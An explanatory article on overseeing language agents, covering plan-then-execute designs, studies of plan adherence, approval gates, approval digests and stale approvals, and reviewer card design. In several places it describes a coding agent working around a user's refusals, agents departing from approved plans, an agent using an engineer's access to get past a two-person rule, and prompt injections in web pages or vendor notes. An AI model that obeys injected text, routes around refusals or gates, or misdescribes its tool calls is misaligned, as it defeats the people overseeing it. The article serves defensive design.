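A language agent can write out its plan for a whole task in advance, whereas a robot's preview covers the next second or two. A reviewer can therefore change or reject the agent's approach before it acts. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a bad plan and the agent follows the approved one.

### How a plan-then-execute agent works

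Many language agents choose one action, look at the result and then choose the next, so they have no plan to show. A plan-then-execute agent separates planning from acting. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, describe the usual parts:

1. **Planner.** A capable model turns the request into a list of steps, often in a fixed format that names the tool for each step.
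2. **Verifier (optional).** A person, a second model or a rule-based program looks for mistakes and forbidden actions. A second model should have different instructions from the planner, or it may repeat the planner's mistakes.
3. **Refiner (optional).** A person or program edits the plan to fix what the verifier found.
4. **Executor.** This part carries out the steps one at a time. It can be a smaller model or ordinary code.
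5. **Replanner (optional).** If a step fails or the rest of the plan no longer makes sense, a model rewrites the remaining steps.

A reviewer should know what kind of executor the agent has. If ordinary code turns each step into one tool call, approving a step means approving one call. But if the executor is itself an agent that chooses its own actions, approving a step like "find the latest report" means approving however many searches and downloads it makes to complete it.

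### What a reviewer can judge

Suppose someone asks an agent to send the company's chief executive a summary of a competitor's latest annual report. The planner might write these four steps, which extend an example from Del Rosario and colleagues.

| Step | Known when the reviewer sees the plan | Known only later |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the web for the competitor's latest annual report | Which company | Which page the search finds |
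| 2. Download the report | One file, from outside the company | What the file contains |
| 3. Summarise it in one page | The length | The text |
| 4. Email the summary to the chief executive | One message, one recipient | What the message says |

The reviewer can judge this plan's scope (it sends one email and opens no internal files), its recipient, and the order of its steps. They might also notice that nobody checks the summary before the agent sends it.

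Overseers can't tell from the plan whether the search will find the right year's report or whether the summary will be accurate. If the email's wording matters, someone has to read the draft at an approval gate just before step 4.

A planner should write exact values into the plan wherever it knows them. A step such as "Email the chief executive" leaves the executor to find the address, but if the plan includes the address, the reviewer can check it.

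### What an early plan protects

The web page in step 1 could contain hidden text telling the agent to send the company's files to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that chooses each action after reading the previous result may obey the hidden text. A plan-then-execute agent finishes its plan before it reads anything from outside, so the text can't add a step or make the agent switch to another tool, as Del Rosario and colleagues explain.

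*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that an injection can still manipulate the inputs to tool calls when the list of calls is fixed. In the example, the page could make the summary false or put a malicious link in the email. If step 4 were "email the summary to the contact named in the report", the attacker could also choose the recipient. A fixed plan also doesn't protect against an injection in the user's own prompt, which can happen when the user pastes in a message from someone else.

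Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor only the tool that the current step needs. During the web search, the agent then cannot send an email, whatever instructions the page contains.

A replanner can undo much of this protection. If it reads the web page before rewriting the remaining steps, the hidden text can influence the new plan.

### People trust plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how ordinary users deal with an agent's plans. The analysis covers 248 people recruited online, who each worked through six everyday tasks with an agent that acted on simulated services. One group could edit the plan, another could step in during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Participants who could step in saw each tool call before it ran and could approve it, ask for a different one or write their own.

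The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was correct and three for which it was flawed. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. An answer counted as correct if the participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. The table shows the lowest and highest share of correct answers among the four groups.

| Task | The agent's plan | Correct answers |
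|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | Puts both trades in one step | 11–27% |
| Pay off a credit card | Has no step to look up the full card number | 11–21% |
| Book a television repair | Ends with a step that none of the agent's tools can do | 3–10% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 80–97% |
| Book flights there and back | Correct | 82–90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% |

Most participants trusted the plan whether it was good or bad. Letting them edit the plan did not significantly improve their judgement on any task, and made their judgement worse on the alarm task.

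The currency plan shows why a flawed plan can be convincing. It listed both trades with the right amounts, as numbered items under one main step. But this agent turned each main step into a single tool call, so it made the first trade and skipped the second. Participants could have fixed this by splitting the step in two, and a tutorial had explained how. The task failed every time without editing, and succeeded in only 10–13% of cases with it.

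All three flaws concerned how the agent would turn steps into calls, which is hard to see from the plan's text. The study therefore doesn't show that people would overlook a wrong recipient or an extra payment. The stakes were also low, since the bonus was only five pence for each good plan or correct result. The researchers suggest showing the predicted call next to each step. In the currency plan, this would have shown a single call next to a step that contained two trades.

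Editing also made good plans worse. Average plan quality on a five-point scale fell from 3.8 to 3.6–3.7. On the alarm task, the success rate was 89–95% with the original plan and 75–82% when participants could edit it.

Stepping in during execution helped more consistently, although the gain was clear only in the task about a trip to Japan. The plan for that task was correct, but the agent tended to select an itinerary that did not match the request. The result was right for 22–23% of participants who could step in and 3–6% of those who couldn't. Participants could not have caught this error by reviewing the plan, because the itineraries did not exist yet. Both kinds of involvement made the work more demanding and left participants less confident.

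Even with a perfect plan, the agent got 235 of 717 tasks wrong. That failure rate is out of date, because the agent ran on GPT-3.5, which made many more mistakes than current models. People are probably still just as ready to trust a tidy plan.

Del Rosario and colleagues cite this study to argue that, in critical systems, an expert should approve the plan before the agent acts. An expert who knows the agent's tools might well have spotted the flaws that these participants missed. But the Japan result suggests that expert approval should be used in addition to checks during execution.

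### Whether agents follow their own plans

In the simplest design, the developer adds the plan to the model's input, and the model then chooses its actions one at a time. Nothing forces it to follow the plan, so the steps are tentative even if a person has approved them.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents of this kind keep to their plans. They tested three models on four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs). Each model wrote a plan and then worked through the task with the plan in view. They ran everything three times.

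A rule-based program then compared each plan with the actions. It removed any text that didn't describe an action and tried to match every remaining step to something the agent did. The program counted the plan as followed only if the agent did all these steps in the planned order, but it allowed extra actions in between. In one run, the plan was to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine. The agent went to two countertops before it found the mug, and the program allowed this.

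| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The abstract's range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks leaves out the 12.1% figure. WebArena was the only benchmark on which any model kept to more than half of its plans.

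Longer plans fared much worse. These are the results for Qwen3.6, by the number of steps in the plan:

| Benchmark | Shortest plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | More than 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 66.7% | 36.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0% (few plans) |
| Mind2Web | 62.4% | 31.5% | 17.9% | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% | 3.6% |
| WebArena | 65.9% | 59.1% | 39.7% | 18.4% | 5.4% |

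On Mind2Web, the figures for four or more steps are roughly consistent with each step having a 77% chance of happening as planned. At that rate, six steps would all happen as shown only 21% of the time, compared with 74% in the earlier lookahead example.

Stronger agents may do considerably better. An agent that gets stuck has good reason to abandon its plan, and the three models, which are small or mid-sized, often failed the tasks. Qwen3.6 completed fewer than 4% of the Mind2Web tasks when it worked this way.

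The measure is also rough. It counts a whole plan as broken if the agent sensibly skips one unnecessary step, yet an agent could send an unplanned email and still pass. Two people who judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs agreed on only 71. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.35, and the program's agreement with each of them was 0.31 and 0.34. If the program misreads some steps, longer plans are more likely to be wrongly counted as broken, so measurement error may explain part of the decline.

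On ALFWorld, plan quality also had almost no relationship to whether the agent completed the task. A model graded each plan without seeing how the run went, and the correlations between its grades and task completion were at most 0.18.

Agents treat other written instructions in a similar way. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared 2,053 instructions that software projects had written for coding agents with the changes the agents made. Average compliance was 59.8%, which mostly reflects a split between instructions that agents always followed and ones they never followed. A team can therefore learn a lot by testing which instructions its agent ignores.

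### Scoring plan adherence

A single pass or fail doesn't show how an agent departed from its plan. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, developed a more detailed score and applied it to 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four different models. The standard plan, which the developers supplied, had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The score has three parts:

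- **Coverage** is the share of planned phases that occurred.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases that first occurred in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of planned phases plus the number of unplanned kinds of phase.

The overall score is the cube root of the three multiplied together. The table applies it to three runs.

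| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts reproducing the bug before looking at the code | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Patches the code without reproducing the bug or validating the patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Follows the whole plan, then submits the change to the project unasked | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

The third run gets the highest score, although it is the only one in which the agent did something outside its plan that other people would see. The score would stay the same if the agent submitted ten changes, because fidelity counts each kind of phase once, however often it occurs. A score like this is useful for comparing agents or versions of an agent, but an overseer can't use it to decide when to step in.

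Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced violations and helped it fix more bugs. On a harder benchmark, adherence fell by 13% on average.

Liu and colleagues also found that a poor plan led to worse results than no plan at all. Some changes that looked like improvements also made results worse, such as adding an initial phase to run the project's existing tests. A reviewer who adds a sensible-looking step can therefore make the agent less likely to succeed, much as participants in the user study spoiled good plans. A team that expects reviewers to make the same edit often should first test how that edit affects the results.

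### Making the executor enforce the plan

A model can still depart from the plan after a reminder. To commit the agent to the approved steps, the developer has to build them into the executor. The harness can store the approved plan, give the model one step at a time with only the tool for that step, and refuse any other tool call.

Oota and colleagues compared four executors that build the plan into how the agent runs. The table shows the share of tasks that DeepSeek-V4 completed with each.

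| Executor | How it uses the plan | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model sees the plan but may ignore it | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Fixed | Follows the plan without changing it | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Revising | Can rewrite the remaining steps after each result | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Hierarchical | Splits the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
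| Search | Tries up to four plans and keeps the best result | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

The abstract's headline result, a rise from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, comes from the search executor, which resets the simulation before each attempt. Such resets are rarely possible in real tasks, and the reviewer would also have to approve up to four plans. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, since three ordinary runs with the same method of choosing the best one reached only 52.6%.

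The fixed executor is the relevant comparison for a reviewer who approves one plan and expects the agent to follow it. It improved performance on ALFWorld, made little difference on SWE-bench and reduced performance on WebArena, perhaps because websites often differ from what the planner expected. Enforcing a plan makes an agent more predictable but can make it less capable.

An executor can also follow a plan without finishing it. The agents had a limit of 24 actions per task. With the fixed executor, DeepSeek-V4 completed every step of its plan in 59% of ALFWorld tasks but in only 1% of SWE-bench tasks. A reviewer should therefore check that it would be safe to stop partway through a plan.

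The researchers did not run their checking program on these executors, because the order of steps is built into them. The executors therefore always start the right step, but the model can still carry it out badly, as when the agent chose the wrong itinerary for Japan. A model could also write a plan to mislead its reviewer, so the harness has to check the actual calls as well.

### When a changed plan needs new approval

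An agent often has good reasons to change its plan. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that permission given at the start can't cover everything, because new subgoals emerge as the agent works. Fifteen of the 21 agent products they examined ask for approval during the run. But if an agent asks again after every small change, reviewers will soon stop reading the requests.

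A workable rule is to require new approval whenever the change could have an effect that the reviewer has not approved. A program can apply this by comparing the new steps with the approved plan. It should ask the reviewer if:

- a new step changes something or sends something out
- an approved action now has a different target or recipient, a larger amount or different data
- the agent would repeat an action that it can't undo
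- a check that came before an action is missing or now comes after it

Otherwise, the agent can carry on and record the change. This is how the rule applies to the plan for the annual report:

| Change | New approval? |
|---|---|
| The first website is down, so the agent searches another | No |
| The report comes in two parts, so the agent downloads both | No |
| The agent finds no report and stops | No, but it should tell the user |
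| The agent adds the finance director to the email | Yes, because the recipient is new |
| The agent attaches an internal sales forecast for comparison | Yes, because it would send different data |
| The email tool reports an error, so the agent tries again | Yes, unless the harness can confirm that the first email wasn't sent |

The agent shouldn't decide whether a change is harmless, since a prompt injection may have caused it. For the same reason, the program should compare the tools and arguments rather than rely on the agent's explanation. When the program does ask the reviewer, it should show what has changed since the approved version, not just the new plan.

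This rule comes from reasoning about consequences, not from an experiment, so a team should first try it on recordings of past runs and check whether it misses any harmful changes.

Adherence also needs to be scored against the approved version of the plan. Oota and colleagues told the model that graded adherence to use the latest plan if the agent had revised it. That is reasonable for studying whether agents do what they last planned, but an agent could add a payment to its plan after approval, make the payment and still get a perfect score. In their ALFWorld tests, the executor that could revise its plan completed 100% of its planned steps with all three models, but with DeepSeek-V4 it solved only 63% of the tasks.

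### A robot's stated plan and its movements

Some VLAs also write a short plan in words before they act. An executor can't enforce such a plan by blocking tool calls that depart from it, because the policy itself turns an instruction like "keep to the lane" into a path. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes the resulting mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions, and proposes checking for it while the robot is running.

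In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) examined this gap in a model for self-driving cars. They compared the model before and after further training that rewarded good driving. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether each version's explanation fitted what was on the road. After the training, the predicted path often came closer to a human driver's even when the explanation had not improved or had become worse, so better driving was not a reliable sign of better explanations.

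Even when the model's explanation matches the path, it may not describe what caused the path. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model explains that it is changing lanes because the tree is in the way. If the researchers edit the tree out of the image and the car still changes lanes, something else caused the manoeuvre.

The researchers trained a second model to check whether the description fits the scene, the reasons fit the description, the manoeuvre fits the reasons, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the reasons. They used the results of these checks as a reward when training the first model. On driving scenes the first model had not seen, this training improved consistency by 4% over an existing method that rewards agreement between words and actions, and by 18% over training on the path alone.

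An overseer who wants to stop a dangerous manoeuvre mainly needs to know whether the path matches the stated manoeuvre. A program can check this before the car follows the path. But if the overseer lets the car change lanes because of the model's explanation that the next lane is clear, the car also needs a separate check, from its cameras or other sensors, that the lane is clear.

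## Holding a tool call until it is approved

An overseer has to see the complete tool call before it runs to check an email's exact wording, so the harness holds the call at an approval gate. Most of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues surveyed have such gates. As of April 2026, 16 of the products let users limit what the agent could access, and 14 let users write rules for the agent.

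Holding a tool call for approval protects the overseer only if the call that runs is the one they approved. Approve and reject buttons alone don't ensure this.

### From proposal to decision

Suppose a furniture maker's sales agent has prepared a quote for Hartley Hotels: 40 chairs at $120 each, or $4,800. A sales manager has to approve every email that contains a price. The gate works in five steps:

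1. The agent proposes a call to `send_email`, with a recipient, subject, text and attachment.
2. The harness recognises that this call needs approval. It holds the call and saves the state of the task, since the answer may take hours and the server may restart in the meantime.
3. The manager sees a card, a small panel that shows the held call.
4. The manager allows the email, edits it or refuses it.
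5. The harness carries out the decision. If nobody answers in time, the request expires.

Two current frameworks handle these steps differently. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a system in which the model writes a short program that calls several tools. When the program reaches a call that needs approval, the harness records the call and stops the program. After the approval, the harness runs the same program from the start. For calls that have already run, it gives the program the recorded results instead of running them again. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, saves the agent's state at the pause and loads it when the overseer answers.

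| | Cloudflare Code Mode | LangChain |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Approve or reject | Approve, edit, reject, or reply in the tool's place |
| After a refusal | The program ends | The agent skips the call and receives the reviewer's feedback |
| If nobody answers | The request stays open until a clean-up routine rejects it | The request stays open |

LangChain's documentation warns of several ways an overseer's answer can go wrong. For example, the "reply" option is meant for tools that ask the user a question, and the agent treats the reply as a successful result. A manager who uses it to answer "don't send this" to a proposed email could lead the agent to act as if the email had been sent.

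A developer can also write a rule for which calls pause, and LangChain applies this rule again when the agent resumes. For example, the rule might require approval only if the customer is new. If the manager refuses the email but a colleague has meanwhile added Hartley Hotels to the customer list, the rule no longer requires approval, so LangChain ignores the refusal and sends the email. The rule should therefore depend only on the held call, which doesn't change during the wait.

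A tool call can also run twice. If a reviewer answers several requests together and one answer is invalid, the other calls may run while their requests still appear open. Answering those requests again runs the calls a second time. A team should test refusals, expired requests and repeated answers as carefully as approvals.

### When nobody answers

An approval request that expires should count as refused. If an irreversible action went ahead on expiry, the gate would become a veto window, and an overseer's silence could mean either that they agreed or that they never saw the request.

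The developer usually has to set up what happens when a request goes unanswered. Cloudflare's clean-up routine marks old requests as rejected, but only if the developer schedules it. Cloudflare's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns* suggests sending a reminder after four hours and passing the request to a manager after 24. One of its examples sets a seven-day limit, treats an empty answer as an expired request and stops with an error. The guide's basic example has the same limit but processes an expense without checking whether the answer is empty. A developer who copied it could end up with expenses being processed because nobody answered in time.

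Refusing a call doesn't undo what the agent did before it asked. If the agent has already marked the quote as "sent" in the customer database, that entry is now wrong. Cloudflare's harness can reverse earlier calls, but only as a separate operation and only for tools whose developer has written a way to reverse them. It is simpler to have the agent update the database after it sends the email.

### Why the gate has to sit outside the agent

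If the gate is an instruction to the model, or a function that the agent's own code is supposed to call, the agent can skip it by mistake or because of a prompt injection. The gate therefore belongs in a part of the harness that every tool call has to pass through.

In Cloudflare's system, the program runs in an isolated environment without passwords or access keys, and by default without direct network access. It can reach outside services only through connectors. The harness intercepts each call before the connector runs it, so the program stops for approval even if it includes no code to request it.

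A gate on one tool is not enough if the agent has another way to do the same thing. An agent that knows the mail server's password, or can run any command on a computer, can send email without `send_email`. Amazon's Kiro agent got past a two-person rule in much the same way, using an engineer's access. The authorization system described in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) also has this limit, even though its core rules were verified with a proof checker. The paper notes that the system's boundary does not isolate arbitrary Python code, so an agent that could run its own Python in the same process might get around the gate.

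The default for new tools matters as well. LangChain pauses only for tools the developer lists, whereas the handler in Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* pauses for every tool the developer has not exempted. If a colleague adds a tool for text messages and forgets the approval settings, the LangChain agent will send messages without approval, while the Strands agent will wait for it.

The gate also has to block the call when part of the gate breaks, which engineers call failing closed. Microsoft's specification for controlling agents has the host application apply each verdict, and covers what happens if the policy check fails. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record from a project that makes website software, describes a gate that didn't fail closed. When the software failed to save the record of an approval, it logged a warning and carried on, so it could run a destructive call without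 any record of who had approved it. The project changed the software so that an approval it can't record doesn't count.

### Three ways to run something else

Even with a sound gate, the email that goes out may differ from the one the manager thought they were approving.

| What went wrong | In the example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's description was inaccurate | The card says "quote attached", but the attachment is an internal price list | Build the card from the actual call |
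| The arguments changed after approval | The agent rewrites the email and offers the chairs for $4,300 | Tie the approval to the exact arguments |
| The world changed in between | A colleague has already sent Hartley Hotels a different quote | Check again just before sending |

Each remedy deals with only one of these problems. An accurate card doesn't stop the agent from changing the email later, and locking the arguments doesn't help if they are out of date.

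### Building the card from the call

An agent might describe its call as "Send Hartley Hotels the quote they asked for". This description would read the same whether the agent attached `quote-1182.pdf` or `price-list.xlsx`, which shows what the company pays its suppliers. The agent may have picked the wrong file, or it may have followed hidden instructions in a document it read. In both cases, the model that made the mistake also wrote the description.

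The harness should therefore take the card's contents from the call it is holding. This is harder for agents that use a web browser, because the pending action may be just a click, and the web page could label a payment button "Continue". *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which software reads the form that the click would submit, rather than the button's label, and extracts the destination, recipient, amount and file.

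The card also shows whether these values came from the user's request or from a web page. If the manager asked for an email to Hartley Hotels but the agent took the address from a page it had visited, the card shows that. The browser draws the card in its own interface, where web pages can't change or cover it. Anything other than an explicit approval counts as a refusal.

Reviewers can't judge some arguments from their raw values alone. "Attachment: quote-1182.pdf" should link to the file, and an address such as `hartley-team` should expand to show the people who will receive the email. The card can still include the agent's explanation, as long as it is labeled as the agent's. The next section covers evidence on which details help reviewers.

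### Tying the approval to the exact arguments

The simplest way to keep the arguments from changing is to run the stored call without asking the model for it again. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a harness that saves the tool's name, its parameters and the records they refer to, and resumes from this snapshot after approval. Cloudflare reruns the program, but ends the run with an error if any call differs from the recorded one.

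Sometimes the agent or another service has to submit the call again, as in Stripe's refund confirmation. The harness then needs a way to recognise the approved version. It can compute a digest, a short code derived from the data, such that changing a single figure in the email would produce a completely different code. For the quote:

digest = hash(tool, sender, recipients, subject, text, contents of the attachment)

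The harness stores this digest with the approval. When the call comes back, it computes the digest again and runs the call only if:

new digest = approved digest, the approval is unused, and the time is before its expiry

The digest has to cover everything that affects the outcome. If it included only the attachment's file name, someone could replace the file after approval without changing the digest. If the manager edits the email, the harness has to compute the digest from the edited version. The harness also has to put the arguments in a fixed order, or the same email could produce two different digests.

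An approval should work only once, because a second identical email is a different action from the first. Agenra uses up the approval before it calls the mail tool. If it waited until afterwards, two copies of the agent could each find the approval unused and send the email. A failed attempt also uses up the approval, so the manager may have to approve the email again. That is reasonable when nobody knows whether the failed attempt sent the email.

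If the agent produces the same text again, Agenra rejects the old approval because it tracks each stored result separately. A digest compares contents, so it would still accept the approval. For the quote, a digest would be enough, since the customer would receive the same email either way.

Some frameworks let one approval cover later calls too. In Strands Agents, a developer can let reviewers answer "trust", which approves the current call and all later calls to the same tool in that session. If a manager trusted `send_email` after checking one quote, the agent could send any later email in that session without review. Developers can exclude particular tools from this option, and should probably exclude email.

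The expiry needs two limits. A request might stay open for a day so that the manager has time to answer, but once approved, the email should go out within minutes. An approval that stays valid for another day leaves more time for the facts to change.

All of this has to happen in the component that executes the call. TYPO3's software already used a digest to detect outdated reviews, but checked it on only one of the two screens where people could approve actions. A check in the executing component would have covered both screens.

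### Checking the world again

Suppose a colleague raises the price of the chairs to $135 at 11:50, and the manager approves the quote at noon. The card and digest are both correct, and the email is exactly what the manager approved, but it offers a price the company no longer charges. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes such an approval as authentic yet stale.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates this with a live agent system. One session read a protected file and asked for approval to change it. While that request was pending, another session got approval and saved a newer version. When the first request was approved, the software checked who was asking, which file to change and whether the permission was still valid. It did not check whether the file had changed, so it overwrote the newer version. Only one run got as far as the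 write, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

Budgets can change in the same way. In an example from *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026), a team has spent nine credits when an agent asks for approval to spend more. Another agent spends some of the remaining budget during the review, so the approved action would now exceed the limit and the software denies it. The software could instead reserve the money when it sends the request, which avoids wasting the reviewer's time but blocks other spending until they answer.

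The harness can recheck in two ways. A version check stops the call if the relevant record has changed at all since the agent read it. A condition check tests whether specific facts still hold, such as that the chairs cost $120 and nobody has sent another quote. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these checks on 16 kinds of operation in a real database, including restarting jobs, deleting files and changing access rights. They changed the data just before each write. In some trials the change was harmless, and in others it made the write unsafe.

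| Check | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the write |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version of the record | 0% | 80% |
| Specific conditions | 0% | 0% |

The condition check looks better only because the researchers had written down the right conditions. When they added five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, the check missed all five. A version check may therefore be better for rare, serious actions, where an unnecessary second approval adds little work. For frequent actions, a team could write conditions and add to them whenever the check misses a hazard.

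The harness should also record the data's version when the agent reads it, rather than rely on the agent to report it. In a replay with proposals from three small language models, Zheng and colleagues had the models report which version they had seen. Some of the reported numbers were wrong but happened to match the changed record, so 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. When the harness recorded the version, no decisions led to unsafe writes.

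The check and the write have to be a single operation. When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, and the researchers made the change between the two steps, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check at all. A database can combine the two steps, but a mail server can't check the chair's price as it sends the quote. The harness can instead check the price immediately before sending the email, which leaves a small gap, or stop colleagues from changing the price until the email has been sent.

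How an agent waits for approval affects how much can change in the meantime. Agent-First Tool API lets the agent do other work while a request is open, so one slow reviewer doesn't hold up everything else. But the agent may then change the facts that the approval depends on. In Cloudflare's system, the rerun program normally sees the old price because the harness gives it recorded results. A developer can have a read run again instead. If the new price then changes the email, the call no longer matches the recorded one, and the run ends before anything is sent.

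### The same principle in payments and cloud software

Banks and software teams tied approvals to exact actions well before AI agents existed. Since September 2019, Article 5 of the EU's Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 has required banks to show the payer the amount and payee of an online payment, and to use an authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total amount and the named payees, which would also be a sensible way to approve ten refunds at once.

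Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that sets up and changes cloud servers, lets a team save a plan to a file, review it and then apply that file. Terraform carries out the saved plan without making a new one, so the arguments stay as they were when the team reviewed them. It also rejects the plan as stale if another Terraform run has changed the recorded state in the meantime. This check can miss a change that someone makes directly in the cloud provider's console, because that doesn't update Terraform's record.

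Payment systems for agents use signatures for the same purpose. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs a "cart mandate" that fixes the items and the price. A buyer who will be absent signs an "intent mandate" in advance. This approves a range of purchases within limits such as a maximum price, and those limits take the place of the card. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an IETF draft, describes a similar signature for agent actions in general. A person confirms their identity and signs the exact authorization, and another company can then check the approval without relying on the agent's operator.

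Agent frameworks are starting to adopt the same approach. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), Microsoft decided in September 2026 that its agent governance toolkit should use approvals that apply to a single action and fail closed.

### When the screen changes before the click

When an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen, several seconds pass between the screenshot and the click, so at almost every step the screen may have changed before the agent acts.

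*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes NightWatch, a system from November 2026 in which a small model watches the screen while the agent works. Just before a click, it estimates whether the target is still there and uncovered, and whether a new dialog has appeared. If the estimated chance of a problem is too high, the harness drops the click and the agent decides again from the current screen.

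In one test, the agent had to choose a cyan square in a colour-matching game. The squares moved during the 5.8 seconds the agent took to produce its click, so the click would have hit an orange square. NightWatch discarded the click, and the agent solved the task on its next attempt.

The researchers tested NightWatch on 49 web tasks where the page changes by itself, running each task three times. With the check before each click, 3.6% of actions with a specific target went ahead after the target had changed, compared with 15.9% without it. Task success was 44.2% with the check and 36.1% without, a difference of about 12 runs out of 147. On ordinary desktop tasks, NightWatch discarded only about three actions per 100 tasks, so the check matters mainly when the screen changes often.

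A simpler method that compares pixels around the target did worse on the web tasks than no check. It couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that made the click wrong, the same weakness Zheng and colleagues found in version checks.

NightWatch's check takes about a quarter of a second, and the screen can change during that time too. Su and colleagues also note that their method can't help when the screen changes faster than the agent can decide, because every click is out of date by the time it is ready. The check only confirms that the button is still there, so for a payment the harness would also need to read the form to confirm that the amount is the same. If a person had approved the discarded click, the new one would need its own approval unless the harness could confirm that it had the same effect.

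### What a refusal covers

A refusal stops one call, but the agent may look for another way to complete its task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permission requests they get from coding agents. One had refused several requests from Codex during a debugging session. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the practitioner felt that it had worked around the refusals. They couldn't tell whether its new approach stayed within the limits they had tried to set.

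This is one person's account. The researchers also surveyed 115 practitioners, but they dropped a question about unexpected agent behaviour after piloting the survey, so the study doesn't show how common such cases are. The behaviour is often intended. For example, in docs.rs' *codex-cli-sdk 0.0.1*, an unofficial toolkit for Codex, "denied" means the agent should try an alternative, and a separate "abort" option stops the session.

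It is useful for the agent to try an alternative if the reviewer objected only to the method. Suppose the manager refuses the email because it has the internal price list attached. The agent could attach the right file and ask again, as the manager wants. But it could also paste the supplier prices into the email, or upload the list to a shared folder and send the link. If neither action needs approval, the manager may never find out.

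Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. The card could offer three answers:

| Answer | What the harness does |
|---|---|
| "Not this version" | Drops the call and lets the agent propose a corrected one |
| "Not this outcome" | Blocks every route to the same effect for the rest of the task |
| "Stop" | Ends the task |

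Blocking an outcome is the hardest option to build. OpenAI's toolkit lets a reviewer reject all further calls to the same tool during a run, but this would block the corrected quote and still allow the upload. The harness needs a rule about the effect, such as "nothing from the price list leaves the company", and must apply it to every tool that can send data out, which requires tracking the data in each call. Agenra labels each stored result and copies the label to anything the agent makes from it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) also tracks where data came from, because actions that are harmless one at a time can together produce a result the user has forbidden.

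A team without such tracking can use a cruder rule. After a reviewer refuses a call because they object to its outcome, the harness could require approval for every outgoing action until the task ends, including actions that normally run without it. Each new card should include the earlier refusal and its reason, since a different reviewer may be on duty by then.

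## How well people and automated reviewers judge proposed actions

Even when a gate holds the right call, harm can occur if the reviewer doesn't recognise what is wrong with it. How often reviewers recognise the problem depends largely on what the card shows and how many cards they have already read.

### What the card shows

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to fill a file called `report.csv` with rows taken straight from the invoices. Later the agent requests approval to send the auditor this file. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

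*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* uses this example and reports how well people caught such requests with four kinds of card:

- A bare prompt describes the action in a few words.
- An exact-call card adds the tool's arguments.
- A log card also includes the user's original instruction and everything the agent has done, in time order.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger has the same facts as the log but connects them. For the invoices, a sentence above the buttons states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass them to the auditor. The card highlights the steps behind this statement and leaves the reviewer to compare it with the instruction.

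Eighty volunteers, 20 for each card, judged 12 requests each, which makes 960 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's rules.

| Card | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

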